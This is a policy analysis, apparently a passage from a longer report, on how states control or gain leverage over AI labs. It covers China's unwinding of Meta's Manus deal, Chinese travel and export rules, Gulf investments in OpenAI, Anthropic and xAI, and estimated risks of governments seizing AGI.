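
Legal registration is the easiest part of an AI lab to move abroad, and moving it gives the lab the least protection from the state. ByteDance's parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands, but its main Chinese subsidiary still has a state-appointed director.

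Weights are also easy to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which can be sent abroad in a little over two hours on a one-gigabit connection. But sending a copy abroad leaves the original where officials can seize it. To keep an AGI from the state, a lab would have to delete every copy at home and have enough chips abroad to run the one it sent. Releasing the weights to everyone wouldn't keep them from the state either, because officials could download them too.

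A lab's people are harder to replace than its other resources, and the state can threaten them more easily. Without them, a lab that moved abroad might be able to run its current model but not build the next one.

### How Manus left China

Before China blocked its sale to Meta, the start-up Manus had tried to move almost everything out of the country. Its founder, Xiao Hong, had been building software tools in Wuhan since about 2015. According to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, the start-up's first Chinese company, Beijing Butterfly Effect, dates from April 2022, and engineers there developed an early version of Manus. A Singapore company followed in about 2023.

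Manus launched in March 2025 as an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research or coding with little supervision. Chinese state media celebrated it as the next DeepSeek. That spring the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment and took a board seat.

In the summer, Manus moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. It laid off staff in China and removed its Chinese online presence, according to ChinaTechNews. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual revenue above $100 million.

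Meta announced its purchase of Manus at the end of December. The companies never published a price, but press estimates ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta promised that no Chinese owners would remain (Fortune's *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025)). The deal closed that month, and Meta began to absorb the business.

### How China undid the sale

On 8 January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the sale complied with rules on technology exports, data transfers and investment abroad. In March the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main planning agency, summoned Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Both lived in Singapore. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts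 Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

Accounts differ on how formal this restriction was. The *Wall Street Journal* described it as guidance rather than a formal exit ban, and the commerce ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter. The distinction may have made little practical difference, since Xiao still hadn't returned to Singapore by mid-August.

On 27 April, the commission issued a one-sentence order that prohibited the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project" and required the parties to withdraw. The order gave no reasons and named no company. Under China's Foreign Investment Law, nobody can appeal such a decision in the courts or within the administration. *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a memo by the law firm O'Melveny, notes that China had never before used its foreign investment review rules to reverse a completed deal.

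Although the deal was formally an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one, Chinese law covers foreign investment made in China "directly or indirectly", and Chambers' analysis suggests that officials treated the purchase as an indirect investment in a Chinese project. The word "project" would let them count the original research, the team and the technology as one business, wherever its companies were registered. This is a reconstruction, since the order contains no explanation. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, similarly concludes that moving to Singapore will not free a business that is still, in substance, a Chinese strategic asset.

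China could not make a company in California give up its purchase through a legal theory alone. But it could act against the two founders, and it had some commercial influence over Meta, which earned about $18 billion from advertisers in China in 2024. No public evidence shows which mattered more.

Meta cut Manus staff off from its internal data systems at the start of June. On 11 August, Manus told users that it would become independent again and delete data that some of them had generated since the purchase. By early September, it was operating independently under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

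The *Financial Times* reported in August that China planned to lift the founders' travel ban. According to that report, as relayed by Now Finance's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, regulators had promised not to interfere with Manus's operations once the separation was complete, and Xiao had told staff to expect a return to Singapore soon. The timing suggests that the founders' freedom to travel depended on undoing the sale.

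### Who owns Manus now

In July, Tencent was negotiating to become Manus's largest shareholder, with a stake of less than half. *Tencent in talks to become Manus' largest shareholder* (Dina, 2026) describes a plan for earlier investors to buy Manus back at the $2 billion valuation Meta had paid. On 8 October, Manus's parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the investment, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also invested, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars.

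All five investors do most of their business in China, and a grandson of the former president Jiang Zemin co-founded Boyu. Benchmark was not among the investors named. The stake sizes are not public, so it is unclear whether Tencent became the largest shareholder. Manus has also considered a joint venture registered in China, which would bring part of the company's registration back there and could prepare it for a stock market listing in Hong Kong in 2027 or later.

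China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus but did not take over the company. The founders still run Manus, and its annualised revenue had reportedly reached $500 million by June. There is no sign that officials have told its engineers how to build the product. Manus relied on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so the sale would not have given Meta a Chinese frontier model. Officials would have a much stronger reason to stop a lab from leaving with an AGI.

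### New limits on travel

China intervened in the Manus sale after the company had left. Its newer rules make it harder to leave in the first place.

In May, Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad. China already had such limits for some university researchers, nuclear scientists and managers of state-owned companies. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials had extended the requirement to the families of some founders and executives in AI and chips. According to a summary of that report in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026), even a short holiday by a spouse or child could need approval. The government has not confirmed this, and the number of families covered is unclear.

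The family rule could be important because a founder on an approved business trip can decide not to come home, but is much less likely to if the rest of the family is in China. Officials reportedly want to stop technical knowledge leaking through staff or their relatives. Outside observers suspect that officials also want to prevent whole families from fleeing.

Since 15 September, a new exit and entry regulation has let Chinese authorities stop citizens from leaving the country if they might endanger China's "industrial or technological security", or if they have broken the rules on importing and exporting technology. Citizens who commit illegal acts abroad can also be banned from leaving for six months to three years after they return.

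Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, says officials could easily adjust such vague terms, and that outsiders will learn how broadly they apply only from actual cases. Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University, also quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), sees the regulation as a warning against leaks in sensitive fields.

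### Draft controls on exporting AI

On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in large models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would fill a gap in the existing list of restricted technologies. One AI-related entry on that list covers speech technology and AI interfaces only if they are designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages, so it may not have covered what Manus made.

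Beijing's proposed AI export controls would cover running a model on servers abroad if the model contains restricted technology. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and that the controls would not apply to technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Companies would get simpler licences for open-source exports and for running their own data centres overseas.

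These exemptions let a lab earn money abroad without moving its technology there. A foreign customer could send questions to an AGI in Shanghai and receive answers, while the weights, servers and engineers stayed within reach of Chinese officials.

The exemption for published technology may not help a lab that wants to release a new open-weight model, because the model's weights are not yet public. Officials could routinely approve such releases and still refuse an important one. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion article, argues that Beijing is making clear that it could cut off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so now.

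The controls were still a draft when public consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain technology transfers since the day of the announcement. Registration gives officials early notice that a lab is moving technology abroad. It may also strengthen the travel rules, since an engineer who transfers technology without registering it could face an exit ban for breaking export law.

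### Beijing's reasons and Western parallels

The commerce ministry says it wants to stop dangerous technology from spreading out of control, and gives the example of AI that writes and alters malicious code to attack critical infrastructure. It also says that China has revised the list routinely since 2001, that the changes target no particular country, and that other major economies have similar controls (Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026)). Chambers' analysis adds an industrial motive, which is to stop founders from using China's engineers, data and cheap electricity to build a company and then selling it to an American competitor.

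The United States has similar concerns. It restricts sales of advanced chips to China and has limited American investment in some Chinese AI companies since January 2025. That month, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it before companies had to comply. American officials can also block foreign purchases of American companies on security grounds, much as China did with Manus.

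The closest parallel is TikTok, where a government also decided who could own a company registered elsewhere. In 2020 the United States ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and in 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the app unless ByteDance gave up control. By January 2026 American investors held a majority of a new company running the American service, and ByteDance held 19.9%.

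But ByteDance could challenge the law up to the Supreme Court, which upheld it unanimously and gave its reasons, while Manus had no court to go to. The United States also didn't stop TikTok's executives from going home during the dispute. Control over founders' travel is the main reason to treat China's restrictions differently. A company that has lost a sale can look for another buyer, while founders who can't leave have little choice but to cooperate.

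### Telegram after its founder left Russia

Pavel Durov's departure from Russia in 2014 was more successful than that of Yandex's founder, who left with only a few small businesses. Durov had lost VKontakte but kept the money from his shares. He also had Telegram, a messaging app he and his brother Nikolai had launched in 2013 through companies outside Russia. Some of VKontakte's engineers joined them, and Telegram settled in Dubai in 2017.

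When the Russian security service demanded the means to decrypt Telegram messages, the company refused. Its founder, Pavel Durov, could refuse because Russian police could not reach him, his engineers or the app's main servers. Russia tried to block the app in April 2018, but people kept using it, and the government lifted the ban in June 2020. The state could still pressure Telegram's Russian users, and in August 2025 it restricted voice calls on the app while promoting Max, the state-backed alternative.

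Leaving Russia didn't put Durov beyond the reach of other governments. French police arrested him near Paris in August 2024, and prosecutors accused him of complicity in crimes that people had committed on Telegram, including drug dealing and sharing child abuse images. They also accused the company of refusing to cooperate with lawful requests for information. A judge released him on bail of €5 million but barred him from leaving France. He got permission to travel to Dubai in March 2025, and the remaining travel limits ended that November, but the investigation continued. He denies wrongdoing.

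A month after the arrest, Telegram announced that it would give authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. It had previously limited this to terrorism suspects. France got more cooperation from Telegram than Russia had in years of trying, partly because French police could detain its founder.

Durov's lawyers could argue his case before independent judges, which makes France a safer place to face pressure than Russia. But his arrest there shows that a founder who leaves one state still depends on others. An AGI lab would be more exposed than Telegram because it would need large data centres and advanced chips, and any government that controlled either could make demands of the lab.

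### Where Chinese AI researchers work

The best-known data on the movement of AI researchers come from the think tank MacroPolo, which studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among roughly the top fifth in 2022, 47% had taken their first degree in China, but only 28% worked there, while 42% worked in the United States. China's 28% share was up from 11% in 2019, so the country was already keeping or attracting many more researchers before it tightened its travel rules.

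The Carnegie Endowment found that, of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Many had probably first gone abroad as students, before any government had a reason to stop them.

The staff of Chinese frontier labs may have fewer foreign connections. A 2025 Hoover Institution study of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

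These studies mostly predate the 2026 restrictions, so they cannot show how many researchers the new rules have kept in China. Papers also reveal little about people who work on secret projects. The studies do suggest that someone who wants to work beyond the Chinese state's reach has a much better chance of doing so early in their career than after joining a leading lab.

### What this implies for the takeover chance

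The 0.9 chance of takeover (q) for DeepSeek and Moonshot is based on the assumption that a lab's people and computers stay in China. If a lab might leave before officials act, q would be 0.9 times the chance that it stays.

Before 2026, a small lab with foreign investors might have had a 25% chance of getting its people and technology out in time, which would make q about 0.68. If the new rules cut that chance to 3%, q would rise to about 0.87. With the invented autocracy's risks (S of 60% and F of 30%), the total risk under private control would rise from about 50% to 56%. That is a larger change than differences in ownership between Chinese labs seemed to make.

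The rules would make much less difference to Alibaba or ByteDance. Both have thousands of employees and huge businesses in China, so neither could have moved quickly or secretly even before 2026.

The calculation also treats any lab that manages to leave as an independent firm, although its new host country might take it over. In the United States, for example, q would be roughly 0.4 to 0.65.

Barring AI founders and their firms from leaving may raise q even if none of them tries to. When founders could credibly threaten to leave, officials had a reason to limit their demands. Now officials can demand more, and do so earlier, while a model is still in training and its makers might otherwise have taken it abroad.

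## What authoritarian governments gain by investing in Western AI labs

A government that cannot seize a foreign lab can still gain influence over it by buying part of it or supplying its computing power. The Gulf monarchies do both. Their funds own shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which are private companies in a country with elections and working courts. Some autocratic rulers therefore profit from these labs and might influence them.

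### The holdings in late 2026

The largest known Gulf investor in frontier labs is MGX, a technology investment firm that Abu Dhabi launched in 2024. Its founding partners were the AI company G42 and Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). Saudi Arabia invests mainly through Humain, an AI company backed by its Public Investment Fund, and Qatar through the Qatar Investment Authority. The table draws on Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* for MGX, Fortune (2026) for xAI, and EnterpriseAM and Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* for Qatar. Except for Humain's $3 billion, each sum is the total from all investors in that round.

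| Lab | Investor | Known investments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX | Co-led a $122 billion round in March 2026, after several earlier investments |
| Anthropic | MGX | Co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026, joined a $65 billion round that spring, and bought more shares at the stock market listing in November |
| Anthropic | Qatar Investment Authority | Joined a $13 billion round in 2025 and the $65 billion round in 2026 |
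| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Humain | $3 billion in early 2026, since converted into SpaceX shares |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | MGX | Joined the same $20 billion round as Humain |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Qatar Investment Authority, Oman Investment Authority, Saudi Arabia's Kingdom Holding | Joined a round in December 2024 |

The funds have not published what percentage of each lab they own, but MGX's spokesperson said its paper profit on Anthropic was about $20 billion after the first day of trading. Anthropic's market value was roughly $1.75 trillion that day, so MGX must own at least 1.1% of the lab.

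MGX may soon own more of OpenAI. In October, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which it had set itself, and Emirati funds were considering investing up to $10 billion, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI洽谈阿联酋资本参与300亿美元融资* (2026). By 6 November, OpenAI had cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. 钛媒体's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方* reported that an Emirati group including MGX was expected to be the largest investor.

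### Who directs the money

MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the Emirates' national security adviser and deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi (Quartz, 2026), and a brother of the country's president. He also chairs G42, which is building the data centres that OpenAI will use in Abu Dhabi, and International Holding Company, a conglomerate that invested in SpaceX in 2022.

An intelligence chief who wanted a favour from a lab would usually have to persuade a separate investor to press for it. Tahnoon could ask for it himself as the lab's shareholder, its landlord or a representative of the state, and the lab's managers would know he was all three. G42's history adds to the concern. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials considered ToTok, a messaging app with links to G42, an Emirati spying tool. ToTok's makers denied this.

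Saudi Arabia concentrates power in a similar way. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs both Humain and the Public Investment Fund. Qatar's fund is further from the security services, since its chairman in recent years has been the central bank governor, but he too belongs to the ruling family.

### What a stake can bring

An investor who holds shares in a lab may get votes, a board seat or private information. The investor may also get access to the lab's models, or have influence because the lab hopes for more money later. The known deals differ more in access and money than in votes.

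| | OpenAI and MGX | Anthropic, MGX and Qatar | xAI and Humain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Terms not public | Share class not public | Minority stake; Elon Musk controls SpaceX |
| Board seat | None; the OpenAI Foundation appoints the board | None known | None known |
| Technical information | Terms not public | Terms not public | Terms not public |
| Access to models | Separate agreements with Abu Dhabi's government | No special access known | 2025 agreement to offer xAI's Grok across Saudi Arabia |
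| Need for the investor's money | High while OpenAI stays private | Low since the listing | Low since SpaceX's listing |
| Data centres in the investor's country | 1 gigawatt under construction | None announced | 500 megawatts planned with Humain |

Anthropic's voting rules give outside investors little say. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects three of the seven directors, and a separate trust elects the other four. Even all the ordinary voting shares combined therefore cannot elect a director if the founders object. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely.

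MGX accepts board seats where it can get them. It owns 15% of the new company that runs TikTok's American service, and an MGX executive became a director there. Its absence from the labs' boards therefore reflects how the labs divide power more than what MGX wants.

When a lab is running out of money, an investor's votes matter less than the funding it could withdraw. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, $10 billion would buy about 0.8% of OpenAI but make up half of the $20 billion round. If MGX withdrew, OpenAI would have to find another investor or spend less on computing power. It could not sell shares to the public instead, because it had postponed its stock market listing until at least 2027. Anthropic is less exposed because, according to Zinner, it expects to keep about $117 billion from its listing and a simultaneous private sale of shares.

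Investors can also negotiate several things at once. In early November, while the funding talks continued, OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and government use of AI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). No public evidence shows that the funding depended on those agreements, but OpenAI had a reason to please the same small group of officials in both sets of talks.

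### The campus in Abu Dhabi

A lab's dependence on a foreign government is strongest when that government supplies its computing power. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 26-square-kilometre AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use 5 gigawatts of electricity, according to The Times of Israel. Its first part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. As part of the deal, the Emirates also agreed to invest in OpenAI's data centres in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*.

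Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that builders have finished the first two buildings, which will supply 200 megawatts, and that G42's data-centre company is now preparing them for use. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates that they will hold the equivalent of 253,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It projects that the full gigawatt will be ready in early 2028, with the equivalent of about 2 million H100s, at a cost of $37.9 billion. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so the first 200 megawatts would be useful but it could manage without them, whereas a full gigawatt would be harder to replace at short notice.

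Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI will use them. To run a model there, OpenAI must load its weights onto machines in a building that an Emirati company operates. Encryption can make the weights hard to copy, but it cannot stop someone from turning off the electricity or detaining the local staff. The UAE could therefore shut the model down at that site and might be able to steal it. It would not control training unless OpenAI trained its models there and let Emirati staff take part.

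Washington controls the supply of chips. In November 2025 it approved the export of 35,000 advanced Nvidia processors to G42 and Humain, with strict security and reporting conditions. A much looser rule took effect on 10 July 2026. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who can now receive advanced chips in the Emirates without a licence:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies
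- eight American companies and their subsidiaries, including OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, but not Anthropic
- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until 6 April 2027

After that date, G42 and Core42 will need a new approval unless they have become American companies. Other Emirati companies still need a licence, though the Commerce Department says it intends to look favourably on applications involving MGX.

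Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) says the rule gives the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to American AI technology. That is fair for the government but overstated for G42, whose approval has an expiry date that Washington can use as leverage. The article's more worrying objection is that American officials had used export licences to limit China's remote access to Emirati data centres, and those limits no longer apply where no licence is needed.

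Governments other than that of the Emirates could also interrupt the campus's operations. Iran attacked data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain during its 2026 war with the United States and Israel, and its Revolutionary Guards threatened Stargate UAE in a video. A lab that keeps copies of its model elsewhere could recover from an attack, but it might lose a large part of its computing power during an international crisis, when AGI could matter most.

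### The argument over Gulf money

When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on security grounds. A company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, bought about $500 million of the shares, which reportedly carried no voting rights.

In July 2025 *WIRED* published a leaked message in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek Gulf investment after all. He accepted that this would probably enrich dictators, but thought it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from it. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) quotes his estimate that the region had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and reports his view that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money.

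Amodei wanted the stakes to be "purely financial", with no leverage for the investors. But he predicted that they might still gain "soft power", because a company will hesitate to refuse other requests from a fund that seems likely to invest again. He doubted that Anthropic could raise the largest possible sums without agreeing to some of those requests. He blamed a race to the bottom, in which each company gains by building closer ties to the Gulf than its competitors and no company can stop it alone.

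Defenders of the investments say that a small shareholder cannot tell a lab what to build, and that the money ties the Gulf to American technology instead of China's. Some evidence supports the second claim. G42 removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments before Microsoft put $1.5 billion into it in 2024. Gulf states also have less reason to help a Chinese competitor if they would lose money on their American shares.

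But the Emirates has kept other options. MGX is funding a large data-centre campus in France with the French developer Mistral, and Just Security points out that the Emirates made no visible new concession over China or Russia in return for the 2026 chip rule. The dependence is also mutual, because an American lab with billions in Emirati money and a gigawatt of Emirati computing power has reasons to avoid a quarrel with Abu Dhabi.

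### Foreign-investment screening

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for security risks. It can impose conditions on a deal, and the president can block one. The committee can examine any purchase that gives a foreign investor control of an American company. A 2018 law also lets it examine smaller stakes in companies with sensitive technology, but only if the investor gets private technical information, a board seat or observer role, or a say in decisions about the technology.

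A purely financial stake gives an investor none of these, so the committee may have no power to review it. The chipmaker Cerebras tried to use this limit. G42 accounted for 87% of its revenue in the first half of 2024 and had agreed to buy more of its shares. Cerebras notified the committee, then changed the deal so that G42 would get only non-voting shares, and argued that the deal no longer needed a review. The committee still did not clear the deal until March 2025, which delayed Cerebras's stock market listing. The switch to non-voting shares did not reduce Cerebras's dependence on G42 as a customer.

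The law was not written to address the kind of influence Amodei described. A lab's hope of future investment gives the investor no legal right, so it does not count as control or a say in decisions. Data centres abroad fall mainly under export rules, which have just become looser. Investors can also buy listed shares on the open market, and generally have to disclose a stake individually only once it passes 5% of the company. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it examined MGX's investments in the labs.

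The screening also depends on the president. According to Just Security, Tahnoon bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff, and the government later approved the first large chip shipments. This timing does not prove that one was given in exchange for the other, but a president whose family has business ties to an investor is a poor safeguard against that investor.

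### Evidence of actual influence

There is no public evidence that a Gulf fund has changed how an American lab trains a model, decides who may use it or shuts it down. Secret influence would be hard to detect, so this is only modestly reassuring. Anthropic's change of policy is the best evidence about the labs. It refused Saudi money in 2024, took Qatari money in 2025 and let MGX co-lead a round in 2026. Its need for capital changed which investors it would accept even before any Gulf fund had a large stake, and Amodei had openly described this pressure.

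The evidence that investment influences Washington is much stronger. The Commerce Department reportedly authorised chip exports in 2025 only after pressing the Emirates to deliver the investments it had promised. The July 2026 rule justifies better treatment for the Emirates partly by its close ties to the United States, including more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment there, some of it in AI. So far, the Emirates seems to have gained chips, profits and goodwill from its investments, but not control over an American model. The chips could matter more than the shares, because they would let the Emirati state run or train powerful models that no American company could switch off.

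### What this implies for the firm risk

Passive stakes should raise the firm risk, F, only slightly, while dependence on a data centre could raise it more. Suppose an American lab has a 30% chance of running its AGI in Abu Dhabi, and that Emirati officials would then have a 10% chance of copying it or forcing the lab to let them use it. Suppose also that they would use it to entrench their rule in 60% of those cases, which is the state risk in the invented autocracy. The chance of all three happening is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.6, or 1.8%. That would raise F from 15% in the invented democracy to about 16.5%. The increase is less than 1.8 percentage points because in some of these cases someone at the lab would have misused the AGI anyway.

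With a takeover chance of 50% and a state risk of 5%, the advantage of state control would grow from 5 percentage points to about 5.8. It would grow less if an American state project also ran its AGI in Abu Dhabi, because that would raise the state risk too.

These figures depend heavily on where the lab keeps its best model. If OpenAI used the campus only for older models, the chance of running an AGI there might fall from 30% to 3%, and the extra risk to about 0.2 percentage points. The extra risk is probably about as small for Anthropic, which has announced no Gulf data centre and no longer needs further Gulf investment. If a foreign ruler gained the final say over a lab's training, the lab would no longer count as independent, and the risk would be closer to the 60% for an autocratic state than to the 15% for a firm.

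## Whether private firms in autocracies still limit their governments

A Chinese AI lab has no independent court to protect it from the state, and its founders now have little chance of leaving the country. Even so, a government that depends on private companies may be less free to act than one that does everything itself. The question is whether rulers would find it harder to seize or entrench unchecked power if several obedient private labs built AGI than if one state project did.

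A company might limit its government in four ways:

- **Open opposition:** its owner criticises the rulers, funds their opponents or publicly refuses an order.
- **Bargaining:** it uses its jobs, taxes or skills to win a better policy, without challenging the rulers' position.
- **Dispersal:** knowledge, computers and copies of models stay in many hands, so no one person commands all of them.
- **Delay:** it carries out an order slowly, partly or badly.

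### Opposition from business owners

One of the founders of China's private technology industry opposed the government. According to *Shooting the Suns* in The Ideas Letter, Wan Runnan, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, helped start the country's first private computer company, Stone Emerging Industries, in 1984. In 1989 Stone supported the student protesters in Beijing, and the head of its research institute, Cao Siyuan, tried to get the legislature to meet and end martial law. After the army crushed the protests, Wan fled abroad, Cao went to jail, and Stone carried on under other managers.

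Surveys suggest that few later owners wanted to follow Wan's example. Bruce Dickson surveyed business owners and local officials in the late 1990s and again in 2005, for *Red Capitalists in China* (2003) and *Wealth into Power* (2008). Most owners were comfortable with the system that had made them rich, and the Party recruited many of the most successful. Kellee Tsai surveyed more than 1,500 owners for *Capitalism without Democracy* (2007) and found that they had too little in common to act as a political class. Most dealt with their problems privately, and few wanted to press for democracy.

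People in an autocracy may hide their views from researchers, and both sets of surveys predate Xi Jinping's rule and today's AI labs. But owners' behaviour since the surveys gives little reason to think they were hiding much willingness to challenge the government.

Tsai also found that owners had changed the rules without opposing anyone. Until 1988 a private business could not legally employ more than seven people, so many larger ones registered as collectives, known as wearing a "red hat". Local officials allowed this because they wanted economic growth. The national government legalised larger private companies in 1988, and the Party formally opened its membership to their owners in 2002. These changes gave business owners more security and the Party more allies, but did not make the rulers easier to remove.

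### The halted Ant Group listing

The best-known clash between a Chinese technology company and the state began on 24 October 2020, when Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that regulators were stifling innovation. Ma controlled Ant Group, a payments and lending company that planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November. Ant expected to raise about $34 billion, more than any previous listing, at a valuation above $310 billion.

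Regulators summoned Ma and Ant's two top executives on 2 November and published draft rules on online lending the same day. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that Xi had personally made the decision. Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months, and it is unclear whether officials detained him.

The campaign soon spread beyond Ant. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), and financial regulators told Ant to reorganise under the central bank's supervision. That July, officials removed Didi's ride-hailing app from app stores days after the company listed in New York, and barred companies from tutoring children in school subjects for profit. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, when his share of the votes fell from more than 50% to about 6%. Regulators ended the case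 that July by fining Ant about $1 billion. By then Ant valued itself at less than $80 billion.

The regulators also had sound financial reasons to act. Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans but kept only about 2% on its own books, so banks would have borne most of the losses if borrowers stopped paying. The draft rules would have made online lenders fund at least 30% of the loans they made jointly with banks. Many democracies would have wanted a similar rule, but they would have found it much harder to stop a listing two days before trading, with no court hearing, after regulators had approved it.

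For AGI, how quickly the state acted matters more than why it acted. One of the richest people in China, with hundreds of millions of customers, could not delay the state by even a week. Like Khodorkovsky's arrest in Russia, the case probably deterred far more people from opposing the state than were punished.

### How police contracts helped AI companies

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, found that the success of Chinese facial-recognition companies and the government's political control had strengthened each other. If private AI companies restrained an autocrat, their success might be expected to weaken that control. The study combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with almost 3 million government contracts, then matched these with software records for 7,837 facial-recognition companies. Of these companies, 1,095 had won at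 least one contract from the police or another security agency.

The researchers first tested whether unrest led the police to buy AI. They compared each prefecture, an administrative area below a province, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Some other local change might have caused both, so they repeated the test using only the unrest they could predict from the weather on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. This raised the estimate to between 0.35 and 0.38.

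They then tested whether the technology worked, again with the weather. Their main estimate comes to roughly:

Unrest = 0.92W − 0.01A − 0.23(W × A)

In prefectures where the local police had already bought an average amount of facial recognition, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest than average raised unrest by 0.92. Where the police had bought one standard deviation more than average, the same weather raised it by 0.69, a quarter less. Where they had also bought more cameras, the reduction was about half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which suggests that the reduction came from police use rather than better local government in general. The estimates are imprecise, and the main one is only borderline significant.

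The companies benefited too. In the two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. About five of the extra products were for commercial customers. The company's chance of starting to export also roughly tripled. Companies without contracts did not seem to suffer.

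Beraja and colleagues suggest that police data and revenue both helped. The data may have mattered less for companies like Yitu, whose railway police contract required it to delete everything it had received. The study ends before the chatbot boom, and a count of software products is a poor measure of how advanced they are. The researchers show that private companies can profit from repression and become more innovative as a result, though they do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. They add that a ruler who needs such companies has a reason to respect their property, but companies that are safe because they are useful to the ruler do little to limit the ruler's power.

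Companies can also strengthen state surveillance without a police contract. The Ideas Letter argues that the state can now learn about people's movements, spending and friendships from data that commercial platforms collected for their own purposes. A state-owned shopping site might have collected less data, because it would have had fewer customers.

### Bargaining and delay

After the campaign against Ant, the government gradually became friendlier to private business, because growth had slowed and private investment had stalled. In February 2025 Ma sat in the front row at the same meeting with Xi that DeepSeek's founder attended, and a new law that spring promised private companies fairer treatment. Officials often credit private companies with more than half of China's tax revenue and over 80% of its urban jobs, so the state could not ignore their loss of confidence for long. This gave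 owners as a group some influence that Ma had lacked as an individual, but that influence took more than four years to have an effect, and Ma did not regain control of Ant.

Large technology companies also have skills that officials need. *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China* (Hendrix, 2026) introduces research by Daniela Stockmann and Ting Luo that describes Tencent and Alibaba as essential partners of the state. Such companies can ask for changes to a policy, as Baidu did over driverless cars, and they can delay or refuse to comply. In 2018 the central bank backed a new credit-scoring company, Baihang, and expected its shareholders, who included affiliates of Ant and Tencent, to share their customers' loan data. The *Financial Times* reported in 2019 that Ant and Tencent had refused. Ant's consumer lending service began sending its data to the central bank's own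 credit database only in September 2021, ten months after the halted listing.

This limited the state for about three years. It worked because the data was valuable to Ant and China's leaders did not yet back the central bank in a confrontation. Nothing similar happened once those leaders took an interest. A lab might likewise resist a regulator for years over an ordinary model, but its engineers could expect much less patience over an AGI.

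### Rival labs and rival provinces

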